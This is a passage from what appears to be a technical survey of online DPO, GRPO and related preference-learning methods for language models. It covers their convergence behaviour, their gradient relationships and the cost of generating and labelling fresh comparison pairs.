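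This oscillation comes from overshooting. If training instead takes many small steps on fresh pairs with a fixed reference, the pull towards the reference makes a policy near the balanced policy in this example spiral in towards the balanced policy for every positive β. Online DPO with a small step size is therefore more stable here than iterative DPO that trains each round to completion.

If responses have a consistent ranking, and preferences are stronger between responses further apart in it, repeated rounds of training concentrate the policy on the top response instead of making it oscillate. With α = 1, the policy converges to producing only that response. With α below 1, it can get arbitrarily close to this as β(1 − α) shrinks.

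The paper checked these predictions by building preferences among four responses from human ratings and simulating up to 3,000 rounds. On average, oscillation and concentration both increased when the reference followed the policy more closely, when β was smaller, or when more samples came from the current policy. Cycles appeared in only 118 of 7,497 sets of responses. That share may be higher than in ordinary judgements, because each comparison used a randomly chosen quality, such as helpfulness or verbosity, which makes contradictions more likely. The simulations didn't train a language model, where shared parameters and unfinished rounds could change the outcome.

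### Is GRPO a form of online DPO?

Like online DPO, GRPO learns by comparing responses sampled from the current policy. For pass-or-fail rewards, *Agentic Multi-Turn Reasoning* gives the size of each update. If m of K responses succeed and n fail, the group's gradient is

(√(mn)/K) × (average gradient of the successes − average gradient of the failures),

where each gradient is that of a response's log-probability. The weight is largest when half the responses succeed, and it is zero when all of them succeed or all fail.

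*It Takes Two* (Wu, Ma and colleagues, 2025) reduces the group to two responses. If one succeeds and the other fails, training raises the probability of the success and lowers that of the failure with equal weight. Otherwise, it skips the pair. On average, this still accounts for how hard the prompt is. If the model solves a prompt with probability p, a success gets an average weight of 1 − p and a failure −p, because a response counts only when its partner has the opposite result. A policy gradient with the average reward as its baseline uses the same weights. With larger groups, training also divides these weights by the standard deviation of the rewards, √(p(1 − p)), which puts more emphasis on prompts that the model almost always or almost never solves.

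In their experiments, training with groups of two retained 98.1% of the performance of groups of 16, using one eighth as many sampled responses and 21% of the training time. This supports their view that the contrast between good and bad responses matters more than an accurate baseline.

On such tasks, the first step of online DPO from the reference policy points in the same direction as this two-response method, apart from GRPO's adjustment for response length. This holds without the small-gap condition because there are only two reward levels. After that step, DPO, unlike the two-response method, gives less weight to pairs that already have a large margin.

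The methods also differ in their endpoints. Wu and colleagues leave out GRPO's KL penalty, so the objective they analyse is expected reward, not J. Online DPO keeps a reference policy in its loss, but if a checker always prefers the successful response, the margins grow without limit, as with any one-way labels. The shared direction explains why both methods can raise the success rate, but it doesn't mean that both end at π*.

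Su, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Reveal the Mystery of DPO*, connect the two families through the information each loss needs. Some losses compare the policy with a target distribution, while others compare implicit rewards with true rewards, with gaps between rewards, or only with preference probabilities. DPO uses preference probabilities, which require the least knowledge of the reward.

Their loss for reward gaps, which averages ((r_i − r_j) − h_ij)² over pairs from the current policy, has the cleanest link to the policy gradient. If training treats the sampled pairs as fixed, the gradient of this loss is exactly proportional to −∇J for any network and reward gaps of any size. The loss omits the logistic function that prevented an exact match for DPO, but it needs numerical rewards, not just pairwise labels.

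The paper also claims that ordinary DPO's target isn't the π* of the original derivation, but the earlier proof shows that it is when the judges follow the Bradley–Terry model and the comparisons link all the responses.

### The cost of fresh pairs

*Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026), a mathematical overview, classifies DPO as learning from preferences "without online generations". Online DPO loses this advantage because the model has to write responses for every new batch, which is slow, and a person or an automated judge has to evaluate them.

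Having human judges label fresh pairs would be very expensive. The dataset in the PILAF experiments has 161,000 training prompts, so one iterative round that uses them all needs 161,000 new comparisons. The sampler also affects the expense. Feng and colleagues count two units of sampling for an ordinary fresh pair and an average of three for a PILAF pair. Choosing the best and worst of eight responses requires eight units, four times as many as an ordinary pair, and also four times as much labelling if the judge has to score all eight.

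In practice, a reward model or another language model usually judges the pairs, as in all the online DPO experiments above. This costs less than human labeling, but it brings back the learned reward that DPO was designed to avoid and the risk that the policy exploits the judge's errors. The experiments by Feng et al. and Shi et al. can't be used to detect this problem because the same model supplied the labels and the final scores.

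Training online also shrinks DPO's memory advantage over PPO. PPO keeps four models in memory: the policy, the reference policy, the reward model and the critic. Online DPO with a reward model needs the first three, and so does GRPO with a KL penalty. Online DPO is still useful when the only feedback is a choice between two responses. When a program or reward model can score each response, a policy gradient method can use the size of the reward gap directly.

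Training on fresh pairs also brings back a problem with policy gradient methods, which rarely learn from good responses that the model almost never writes. Mixing in stored pairs keeps such responses in the training data, but the examples' weights then no longer match those in the policy gradient.
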